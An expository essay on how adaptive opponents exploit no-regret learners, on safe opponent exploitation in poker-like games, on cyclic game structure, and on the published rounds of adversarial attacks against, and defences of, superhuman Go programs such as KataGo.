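Copies facing the same opponent multiply both sides of the sum equally, so the switch comes no sooner. If the opponents randomise separately, however, a pool can use a shorter window, as it can under drift. Suppose each opponent plays the move that favours A 60% of the time. A single copy that judges by the last 50 rounds will favour the wrong action about 8% of the time. A hundred copies that pool their reports from a single round will do so only about 2% of the time. With a window that short, they could respond to a change almost at once.

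Neither window protects a learner whose next move the opponent can predict. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, considers the rule of always choosing the action with the highest total. An opponent that keeps the same totals knows what the learner will do and can make that action the wrong one in every round. Hartline proves that every deterministic algorithm has this weakness, so a learner must randomise. Pooled copies running the same deterministic rule on the same data would all fail together.

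One common solution is exponential weights, which gives each action a probability that rises with its total pay-off so far. With two actions and pay-offs between 0 and 1, Hartline's bound on its regret is about 0.017 per round after 10,000 rounds. Randomising does not remove the inertia, because the two actions become equally likely only when their totals are equal, which still takes 1,000 rounds in the example.

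### Exploiting a learner that averages its past

An opponent can create this inertia on purpose. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a learner that nearly always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. The paper calls such algorithms mean-based, and they include standard versions of exponential weights and Exp3. The other player, the optimizer, knows how the learner chooses and plans ahead.

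Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is the most the optimizer can earn per round if it publicly commits to a fixed policy and the learner plays a best response. In the following game, based on theirs, the optimizer picks the row and the learner picks the column. Each cell lists the optimizer's pay-off first and the learner's second. Deng and colleagues use an arbitrarily small positive pay-off in the top-left cell; here it is 0.1.

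| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer gets a payoff of 2 when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2. The Stackelberg value, which is the most the optimizer can get by committing to a strategy the learner then best-responds to, is zero.

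Suppose the optimizer plays Top for 1,000 rounds and then Bottom for 1,000, against a learner that always plays the move with the highest total payoff so far. After the first half, the learner's totals are 100 for Left, −1,000 for Mid and 0 for Right. Once the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 100 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid would now earn the learner a point in every round, but its total started the second half so low that it stays below zero until the very end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 900 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 in each of them. The optimizer's average over the whole contest is 0.9 instead of zero.

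The optimizer loses nothing by baiting the learner in this game, because it earns zero while the learner builds up its misleading record. In a zero-sum game, it would lose points during this stage. If the earlier example with actions A and B is zero-sum, the opponent loses 1,000 points while teaching the learner to prefer A, and wins back only 1,000 before the totals are level. Deng and colleagues prove that in any game where the two pay-offs always add up to the same constant, no optimizer can earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run against a learner with low regret. In such games, that value equals the value under perfect play.

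In a zero-sum contest of finite length, an optimizer can make some extra gain against a learner, but no more than the learner's regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that a well-informed optimizer can often gain an amount of that order against a broad family of averaging learners. If the learner reacts slowly, the optimizer can play its equilibrium strategy and gain while the learner is still abandoning bad actions. If the learner reacts quickly, the optimizer can alternate between strategies to keep it moving in the wrong direction.

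The learner limits the damage by setting its step size, which governs how strongly it responds to each round, to about 1/√T. The opponent's total gain over T rounds is then of order √T. Ignoring constants, that is 100 points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, but 0.1 per round over 100 rounds. Pooling can make the step size too large. If M copies report the same pay-offs and the algorithm adds them together without averaging, the step size is effectively multiplied by M. After a long run of one behaviour, the pool switches strategy no sooner than before, but it does so more abruptly, and it becomes more vulnerable to an opponent that alternates.

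The learner's loss outside zero-sum games can also be smaller than it looks. In the Top and Bottom game, the learner scores about zero in total, the same as in the Stackelberg outcome. It misses about 900 points that Mid would have earned in some rounds, but its regret is low because no single action would have done better over all 2,000 rounds. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) therefore describes such learners as more predictable than others, but not necessarily exploitable. It also cites work in which both the learner and the optimizer benefit.

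### What no-swap-regret learning prevents

Swap regret is a stricter test that would detect the missed 900 points. For each action, it measures how much more the learner would have earned by switching to another action in all the rounds when it played that one. Mid would have earned a point in each of the roughly 900 rounds when the learner played Right, so the learner's swap regret is large even though its ordinary regret is not.

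A no-swap-regret algorithm keeps swap regret small relative to the number of rounds. Deng and colleagues prove that, in any game, an optimizer facing such a learner cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. Within each group of rounds where the learner chose the same action, that action must be close to a best response. The optimizer's behaviour in each group therefore amounts to a commitment that the learner has answered correctly, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. If the learner has only two actions, low ordinary regret guarantees low swap regret.

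Hartline describes a method from 2007 that provides this protection by converting any algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low swap regret. But low swap regret does not stop the optimizer from collecting the Stackelberg value, which is often higher than its payoff in any equilibrium of the game without commitment. Deng and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to that value against any learner with low regret. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that this value is also the most an optimizer can get against a no-swap-regret learner, although finding the strategy that achieves it can take a lot of computation.

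### Steering a learner whose aims are unknown

These strategies assume that the optimizer knows the learner's pay-offs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, study an optimizer that knows only its own. They construct two games in which the optimizer's pay-offs are the same but the learner's differ. Whatever method the optimizer uses, some low-regret learner can keep it from telling the games apart well enough, and in one of them it falls short of the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round.

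The result changes if the optimizer knows something about how the learner updates its policy. Zhang and colleagues give two cases in which the optimizer can use this knowledge to work out the learner's pay-offs. In one, the learner has two actions and always adjusts its policy in the direction that would have earned more. In the other, the learner uses a known updating method with known step sizes. The optimizer uses a small share of the rounds to probe the learner, then commits to a policy close to the Stackelberg one. It leaves a margin for error because a small mistake about the learner's pay-offs could otherwise lead the learner to respond differently.

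A pool's size may make this easier for the opponent. When copies share a policy and an updating method, what an opponent learns about one applies to the others, so it could probe many copies instead of studying one for a long time. Forgetting faster does not fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 result that an optimizer can learn to steer a learner that keeps its regret low over every stretch of the contest, even if the optimizer does not know the learner's pay-offs beforehand. Such a learner recovers quickly when the opponent changes, but its quick responses also reveal its pay-offs.

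## Which lessons an opponent can make worthless

An opponent can make a lesson worthless only by changing something the lesson depends on. A counter-strategy becomes worthless when the opponent drops the habit it exploits. An opponent can cancel the advantage of a general skill, such as estimating the odds of a poker hand correctly, only by matching it. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game depends only on the rules, so no legal move by the opponent can lower the expected payoff it guarantees.

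### What equilibrium play gives up

The guarantee holds even when opponents adapt, because it is calculated against their best possible reply. An opponent that has watched a million copies play and knows their full policy still cannot do better than that reply, as long as the next random draw stays secret. Programs built on this principle have beaten professionals at poker and strong human players at Stratego.

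The drawback of equilibrium play is that it does not take advantage of mistakes. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) note in *Best of Both Worlds* that an equilibrium strategy never wins money in a symmetric zero-sum game if it uses every available action, as an even mix of rock, paper and scissors does.

In poker, some mistakes lose money even against a player who isn't trying to exploit them, but usually much less than they would against one who is. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tested programs at two-player limit Texas Hold'em and measured results in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. Against a badly flawed program called A60, a near-equilibrium program won 93, while a program designed to exploit A60 won 2,170.

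### A habit that has to last four times as long

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it earns 0.25 points a round. If the opponent switches to scissors, it loses 1 point a round. Let H be the number of rounds the habit lasts after the learner starts to exploit it, and N the number of rounds the learner then takes to notice that it has ended. The learner's total is

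0.25H − N

This is positive only if the habit lasts more than four times as long as the learner takes to notice the change. Five losses in a row would be a reasonable sign of a change, since under the old habit the learner would lose all of a given five rounds only about once in a thousand times. If the learner relies on that sign, the habit must last more than 20 rounds.

Pooling helps copies find the habit sooner and notice sooner when it ends. A single copy needs about 70 rounds to distinguish this opponent from one that plays all three moves equally often, if it waits for a gap of three standard deviations. A hundred copies facing opponents with the same habit get enough data in one round. If those opponents all switch to scissors together, the copies see a hundred losses at once.

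The opponents can also shorten H by comparing results. An opponent that looks only at its own results needs about 100 rounds to be confident that its losses are not bad luck, while a hundred opponents that compare results have the same evidence after one round. The table assumes that the opponents all switch together, that both sides can change policy immediately, and that the copies already know the habit.

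| | Rounds before the opponents switch | Rounds before the copies notice | Points per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, one opponent | 100 | 5 | +20 |
| 100 pooled copies, isolated opponents | 100 | 1 | +24 |
| 100 pooled copies, opponents that compare results | 1 | 1 | −0.75 |

These figures are calculated, not measured, but they show how a large, visible pool could lose money on a lesson that would have made money for a single copy. The middle row is optimistic, because isolated opponents would probably switch at different times and each copy would have to notice its own opponent's change. An opponent that studies moves as well as results would react even sooner, since a player using the even mix would rarely choose paper five times in a row.

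With very large numbers on both sides, collecting the evidence takes almost no time, so nearly all the delay is the time each side needs to change its behaviour. The lesson is worthwhile only if the opponents take more than four times as long as the pool to change.

### Buying some exploitation for a limited risk

A less extreme policy can improve on the four-to-one ratio. Playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third earns 1/6 of a point a round against the habit, and no opponent can win more than 1/3 of a point a round against this policy. The habit then needs to last only twice as long as the learner takes to notice its end, because rock gives some protection against scissors. Alternating between the even mix and always paper does not improve the ratio, because it reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

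Johanson and colleagues devised a general way to find such policies. The learner starts with a model of the opponent and solves a modified game. In this game, a hidden draw before each hand determines whether the opponent must follow the model, which happens with probability p, or can play anything. The learner's equilibrium strategy in this game is called the restricted Nash response. It is ordinary equilibrium play when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1.

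In the rock-paper-scissors example, the response is the even mix for any p below 2/3, because the free part of the opponent's play can fully offset the excess of rock. For p between 2/3 and 8/9, the response is two-thirds paper and one-third rock. Above 8/9, it is always paper.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the solution to the modified game. The learner in that game maximises p times its earnings against the model, minus (1 − p) times its exploitability. A policy that earned more without being more exploitable would therefore score higher than the solution, which is impossible because the solution has the highest score.

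For their poker tests, they typically built each model from five million observed hands, which a pool could collect much faster than one player. They then compared the best response they could compute with a restricted response whose exploitability they set at about 100. The table gives results for policies aimed at A60, in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

| Policy | Against A60 | Against the near-equilibrium program | Average over eight programs |
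|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −620 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium play | 93 | 0 | 56 |

Even a small update to the opponent reduced the value of a best response. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long their designers had run the same calculation. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, close to the 111 won by the restricted response designed for S1239. It apparently exploited mainly weaknesses that the two versions shared.

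Johanson and colleagues also gave an adaptive player four counter-strategies to choose from and matched it against two programs that it had no models of. The player did better than near-equilibrium play when its counter-strategies were restricted responses, but did poorly when they were best responses. A library of counter-strategies can therefore be useful against an unfamiliar opponent if its entries are cautious enough. But every opponent in these tests was a fixed program, so the results show how much a wrong model hurts performance, not how fast a real opponent would make the model wrong.

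Safe opponent exploitation is stricter, because the player must still expect at least the value of the game while trying to exploit the opponent (Jeary and Turrini, 2023, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*). Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, do this using "gifts", which are mistakes that lower the opponent's expected payoff even against equilibrium play, such as folding an unbeatable hand. The player can risk its gains from gifts on a counter-strategy, and it returns to equilibrium play when those gains run out. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because playing each move with equal probability has an expected payoff of zero against every strategy.

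Müller and colleagues get round this by accepting a small fixed loss. Their method works in stages:

1. Play the equilibrium strategy almost all the time, and give a small weight to a standard learning algorithm.
2. Keep estimating how much better the best fixed policy would have done than equilibrium play.
3. When the difference becomes large enough, double the weight on the learning algorithm, restart it and begin a new stage.

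The first four stages risk losing at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 units relative to equilibrium play, where a unit is the difference between the best and worst results of a single round (2 points in rock-paper-scissors). The player leaves a stage only after its estimated gain there at least equals the amount risked. It therefore enters the fourth stage at least 7 units ahead and can finish at most 1 unit behind. This 1-unit limit applies to the expected loss and does not grow with the length of the match.

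This limit holds against any opponent, but the promise of winnings applies only against oblivious ones. If such an opponent has a lasting weakness, winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An adaptive opponent could return to equilibrium play as soon as the learner began to exploit it. Müller and colleagues leave open how far their result extends to adaptive opponents.

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) limit the risk by calculating it for each policy before their program uses the policy. The program counts the opponent's actions in similar situations and treats a frequency as a habit only once the evidence clearly separates it from equilibrium play. It then finds restricted responses to a cautious model of the habit, calculates the most any opponent could win against each response, and discards those for which this amount exceeds a set limit. A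 wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but cannot push its expected loss beyond the limit.

In Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, Li and Huang set the budget at 0.15 chips per hand. By the end of the matches, the program was earning an average of 0.209 chips per hand above the value of the game, a little under a fifth of what perfect best responses would have earned. Against an opponent that showed a habit as bait and then switched to a best response, the program lost 0.009 chips per hand, while a version without the budget lost 1.25.

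This kind of safety takes a lot of data. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% required about 1,000 observations, and a match of 800 hands provided only tens of observations for each type of situation. The program found something to exploit in only some of the twelve opponents whose slight deviations were spread over all their decisions: one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, it earned nothing from three opponents that made serious blunders, because the situation where they blundered came up too rarely.

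Li and Huang tested one learner at a time, but pooling should help most with slight habits and rare situations like these. A hundred copies facing the same opposing policy could collect 5,000 hands by playing 50 each.

These methods are easiest to apply in small games. Li and Huang's check searches the whole game for the best reply, and Jeary and Turrini extend safe exploitation to approximate equilibria because nobody can compute an exact one for no-limit Texas Hold'em. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, argue that the usual standard of safety is too strict in large games, since a player who isn't trying to exploit anyone may already be exploitable. Modeling the opponent is also hard. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, finds that existing methods fall short even against opponents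 that never change.

### Separating skill from counters

A player may win through greater skill, a style that happens to work against that opponent, or both. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) prove in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, every player has a rating, and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins and losses average to zero over all opponents.

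Suppose program A beats B by 3 points a game, B beats C by 3, and C draws with A. Each program's rating is its average result against all three programs, counting zero against itself. So A's rating is 1, B's is 0 and C's is −1.

| Match | Result | Due to skill | Due to style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B against C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C against A | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The last column is rock-paper-scissors played for 2 points. A beats B by 3 points, 2 of which come from style, and a new version of B could remove those 2 without becoming a better player overall. A pool that recorded only "A beats B by 3" would overestimate how much of the advantage was likely to last.

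The split also depends on which opponents the pool covers. If it contains only games between rock and paper, paper looks stronger. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed, so a counter can look like skill until a new kind of opponent appears. Self-play can fail for a related reason, because an agent that learns only to beat its latest version may go round a cycle without improving.

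### How many different opponents a pool needs

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proposes that games people enjoy share the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the number of styles that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because few policies lose to everyone, then widens in the middle and narrows again towards perfect play.

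The researchers tested this by sampling about 1,000 programs per game for most of the games they studied, and found the predicted shape in games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. *JiangJun* (2023) finds similar evidence in more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), where cycles were most pronounced at middle skill levels.

The middle of the top can be extremely wide. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies. The proof uses artificial players that identify themselves by where they place their first stones and then win or lose according to a prearranged table. People are unlikely to play like this, so we can infer little from the number about how many styles a pool would meet in practice.

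The shape determines how varied the pool's opponents must be. A learner that faces rock, paper and scissors one at a time can go round the cycle forever, but if it must beat all three at once, it needs a policy that is better overall than any of them. The paper proves more generally that if the practice opponents include a full cluster of policies that counter one another, any policy that beats them all belongs to a stronger cluster.

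A pool therefore needs at least one opponent of every important style at its current level, but duplicates do not help. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of a second copy of scissors in rock-paper-scissors, which reveals nothing new about the game. Nobody can calculate how many opponents a large game requires without searching all of it. In simulated learning with the sampled programs, the learner cycled among policies when the set of opponents was small, but it reached the strongest policy in almost all the games of skill when the set was above a critical size.

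Because fewer distinct styles of play remain at high levels of skill, a stronger pool should need fewer distinct opponents and lose less when opponents change style, but this depends on the game. In Colonel Blotto, where two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, the number of policies a player must mix keeps growing as play improves. Conflicts over where to place limited defences may resemble Blotto more than chess. Even in Go, leading programs have lost to attackers that amateurs can beat, so a very strong pool may still not have met every style that could defeat it.

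### Where the equilibrium guarantee ends

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees the value of the game. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. If all three choose at random, everyone averages zero, and nobody can gain by changing alone. But if two of them secretly agree to match each other every round, the third, still choosing at random, is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 point a round.

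The guarantee also fails when two players partly share interests. If everyone drives on the left, doing so is an equilibrium strategy, but it doesn't protect a driver from someone who has switched to the right. A player can still look for the policy with the best worst case, but that worst case may be much poorer than the usual outcome.

Even two-player zero-sum games keep their equilibria only while their rules stay fixed, and outside games, institutions can often change the rules, as when an exchange alters its fees or a legislature bans a tactic. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors league starts counting a win with rock double. An opponent who always plays rock will then beat the even mix, which plays each move a third of the time, by an average of a third of a point a round. The new equilibrium is to play paper half the time and the other moves a quarter each. A pool that still uses the even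 mix will keep losing to that opponent until it learns the new equilibrium.

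## Superhuman Go programs against newly trained attackers

Go's rules do not change, so a lesson about the game can lose value only if opponents start to play differently. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and each tries to surround more of the board. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Because Go is zero-sum, there is in principle a policy that no opponent can exploit. Nobody can calculate it for the full board, so the strongest programs learn by self-play.

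KataGo, an open-source program, learns from a very large pool of games. Volunteers run copies on their own computers and upload the games, and new networks train on the combined record. By July 2026, 1,413 users had contributed about 95 million training games since the public run began in November 2020. When KataGo plays, its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations. More search steps per move make it stronger, and at 4,096 steps it is well beyond the best human players.

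### An attacker trained on a private copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo's network of June 2022. That network stayed frozen, so it learned nothing from its losses. The attacker could not read its weights, but it could submit any position and see which moves the network favoured. Training went as follows:

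1. The attacker started with a random network and played against an early, weak version of KataGo that did not search.
2. It trained only on its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a later version, or to one that searched more.

The first attacker made KataGo pass too early and lose on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack.

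This second attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often falls only one move before it loses the ring.

Wang and colleagues' cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), about 14% of their estimate for training KataGo.

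Amateurs beat this attacker easily. It therefore beats KataGo through a counter-strategy and has hardly any general skill. The results form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Such cycles should be rare among very strong players if the variety of strategies in games of skill shrinks at the highest skill levels.

### One weakness in every copy

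One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the same way without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else ran on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose with.

An attack developed on a private copy will work on all the others, so the attacker has to search for it only once. A search of 2,223 GPU-days comes to about two GPU-days per copy when divided across a thousand copies.

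The same attacker, without further work, was much less effective against independently trained programs. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But these programs shared the underlying weakness, since human players have used cyclic attacks to beat both of them, as well as FineArt and Sai.

### Patching KataGo and attacking it again

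KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later added positions that online players had found, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that searched only 32 steps. Even without search, that network beat the attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps.

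*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued this contest with two later networks. The table combines its results with the earlier ones. The "older attacker" is the original attacker in the 2023 rows and the attacker from the December 2023 row in the last row.

| KataGo network | Older attacker's wins | New attacker's wins, 4,096 steps | New attacker's wins, 65,536 steps |
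|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | – | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | 0% | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 56% |

The attackers were trained differently, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not show that KataGo became easier to beat. The last attacker won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 steps, compared with 27% for the attacker trained specifically against that network. So the network was already vulnerable to a stronger attack than the earlier training had produced.

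Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and plays as if it could capture one back. It can't, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier whole-board position, so a group of the attacker's that had seemed dead survives. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 steps of search, although its success fell sharply with more search. After KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to the training data, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

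Training KataGo on the known attack cut the original attacker's win rate to 0%, but retraining the attacker brought it back up to 92%. Tseng and colleagues do not say how deeply KataGo searched in the games behind the 92% figure. Retraining the attacker took about 1,450 GPU-days, or 8% of the roughly 18,400 used for KataGo's entire training between December 2022 and May 2024. Nearly all of KataGo's training went on ordinary games, however. If the defence's share of the computing matched its share of the games, it took less than 200 GPU-days, so patching the known attacks probably took less computing than finding new ones.

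### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers were patching attacks as others reported them. Tseng and colleagues trained both the attackers and the defender themselves, to test whether a program would become robust if it faced a long series of attackers. They began with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, they trained the defender until it stopped improving, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and 82% against itself. They then froze the defender and trained a new attacker against it, starting from the previous attacker.

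After nine rounds, the researchers matched every attacker against every defender. Because the old attackers still exist, a lesson can be tested against both the attacker it came from and that attacker's successors. The resulting table therefore measures how stale a lesson has become more directly than any historical record could.

With 16 or more search steps per move, defenders usually beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, and at 256 steps they won more than 95% of games against the attacker they had just trained on. Attackers usually beat the defender they had trained against and all the defenders before it. The exceptions were mostly the attackers of rounds five, six and eight, which did poorly against defenders using 16 or more steps. Progress had slowed in those rounds, and two of the three had relatively short training runs.

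The results for the final defender illustrate the pattern.

| Attacker | In the defender's training? | Defender's search steps | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round eight | Yes | 300 | about 3% |
| Round nine | No | 4,096 | 59% |
| Round nine | No | 65,536 | 42% |
| Fresh attacker | No | 512 | 81% |
| Fresh attacker | No | 4,096 | 4% |

The defender thus almost always beat past attackers, but what it had learned was often of little use against the next one. The researchers had accidentally made its memory large enough to hold the games from all previous rounds, and they think this helped it keep beating old attackers. Earlier calculations in which a large pool should forget quickly assumed that old conditions do not return. But anyone can reuse an old attack at any time, and a defender that has forgotten it will lose.

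In a separate test, Tseng and colleagues trained a "fresh attacker" against only the final defender, because a real attacker would not have access to the eight intermediate ones. They started it from an early stage of the original attacker's training, before the original had discovered the cyclic attack, but it still found a new version of that attack. The fresh attacker leaves many of its own stones open to capture and leads the defender to connect its ring with a shape that is normally strong. At the end, the attacker threatens to cut that connection, and the defender loses the whole ring because it protects the connection instead of capturing stones.

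This attacker needed 1,401 GPU-days, less than 5% of all the computing that had gone into the defender. But most of the defender's computing came before its nine rounds of training against attackers. Those rounds, including the training of the attackers it practiced against, took about 6,600 GPU-days, so the new attack used roughly a fifth as much computing as the rounds did.

The attacker trained against KataGo's December 2023 network won only 5% of its games against the final defender, which had not trained against it. By contrast, the round-nine attacker won 36% of its games at 4,096 steps against the December 2023 network, without having trained on that network. The defender's training therefore carried over to at least one new opponent, and was least effective against attackers that had trained against that defender.

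The defence also reduced the program's general skill. The final defender was still superhuman, but the undefended network from June 2022 won 66% of games against it.

### Why the lessons did not generalise

Tseng and colleagues note that a human player who knows how to beat the attack from one of the nine rounds would almost certainly know how to beat them all. The defender has to capture the group inside the ring before losing the ring. The ring's size and position and the shape inside it varied from round to round, and the defenders apparently learned to handle particular versions without learning the principle.

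KataGo's developer made a similar point in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research for general readers. He noted that the new attacker still used a cyclic attack, and he doubted that the particular variant meant much. On this view, the attackers kept exploiting one unfixed weakness, and the defenders' lessons failed because they were too narrow. A defender that had learned the principle would have been able to use it in all nine rounds, whatever the attackers did. The gift attack is better evidence of a separate weakness, since it does not depend on a ring.

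One possible cause was KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and might therefore misjudge a group that loops around a large part of it. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against it at 512 steps. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 steps, where the researchers estimate that the new program is superhuman.

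The transformer's mistakes depended on small details of the position. On a small 11-by-11 board, the researchers set up a ring position that Black should win, but at 512 steps the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the program correctly put White's chance at 1.7%.

A hybrid of the two designs may help somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that its network substantially reduced the cyclic attacker's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues call the hybrid more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable to some cyclic positions.

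They conclude that the weakness probably comes from the way these programs train, or from deep learning in general. In self-play, both players have the same habits. If neither ever tries to build a particular position, the network gets no practice at judging it, no matter how many games the volunteers upload. *Beyond the Board* also suggests that self-play may reinforce predictable patterns that an attacker can use.

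The training record of the transformer program fits this explanation. As it trained on more games of the same kind, its ordinary play improved, but it became more vulnerable to the original cyclic attacker. The same happened to a convolutional program trained for comparison. The transformer also lost a game to a professional who used a notoriously difficult opening called the Flying Dagger. Early versions of KataGo misplayed that opening too, until its developers added positions from it by hand. The transformer's training did not include those positions.

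If variety is the problem, pooling could help by collecting unusual games from many sources. KataGo's developers did this on a small scale, using positions from online players. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but the computing power needed to produce attacks limited their own attempt. The nine rounds of attack took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as the 282 GPU-days for the nine rounds of defence. The researchers suggest looking for ways to generate many different attackers with less computing power, or using other training methods that might discover such strategies without outside help.

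### Advantages the attackers had

The attackers could practise against a frozen program for as long as they liked and could check how it would respond in any position. Few opponents in business or war get this much access. The attackers' low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that practising on the exact target matters a lot for an automated attacker.

Pelrine, the expert who had beaten the KataGo bot, also reproduced several of the later attacks from game records. He needed three attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 search steps with the attack that Tseng and colleagues had trained against the May 2024 network. An earlier attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 steps, and he could make the gift attack work only when KataGo did almost no searching. Limiting access would therefore make some attacks much harder, but anyone can download KataGo. Wang and colleagues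 also point out that an attacker could develop a method on an open program and use it against a closed one.

More search also helped the defenders. Raising the December 2023 network's search from 4,096 to 65,536 steps cut the new attacker's win rate from 65% to 27%. The nine rounds made a clear difference at higher search. Against the final defender, the fresh attacker won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096, and a second fresh attacker's win rate fell similarly, from 91% to 5%. At low search, the defence did little to delay attackers. The first fresh attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 steps after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network.

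It is hard to say how much more training the fresh attackers would have needed to beat the defender at high search. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. The fresh attackers had stalled when the researchers stopped training them, and with more training they might have stayed stalled or improved just as suddenly. The round-nine attacker's 42% at 65,536 steps at least shows that a successful attack existed.

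The defender could not learn during the contest, which is the most important limitation for the question of pooled learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a program update itself while an attacker is still searching for a weakness, but they did not test this. The computing time each side used gives some reason to expect that it would help. A round of defence took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, and a round of attack between 238 and 1,195. With equal computing power, a defender that trained on its losses could often have closed a weakness long before the attacker found another.

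Pooling would make this more effective, because one copy's loss could protect other copies that had not yet met the attacker. But the attacker can do its slow training in private, against a frozen copy, and the defender has nothing to learn from until the first real game.

KataGo adapted slowly at first. After its developers added the first attack positions to its training in December 2022, the network needed several hundred million training steps before the original attacker's win rate fell dramatically. Once examples of the attack from the December 2023 tests entered its training data, it learned to resist that attacker faster.

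These results do not settle how robust the newest Go programs are. The May 2024 network appears to be the latest with published results against newly trained attackers. KataGo's developers began releasing a larger and stronger type of network that month. Tseng and colleagues did not test it because that would have required changes to their software. KataGo's developers announced further strong networks in March and April 2026 but made no claim about their resistance to such attacks.

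## Training on past opponents and playing humans who can adapt

In the Go experiments, each new defender trained against the latest attacker, and the next attacker usually found a way to beat it. Training against a wider range of opponents might teach a defender things that stay useful for longer. Past opponents are an easy source of variety because a developer can store and reuse them.

### Programs that fight in Core War

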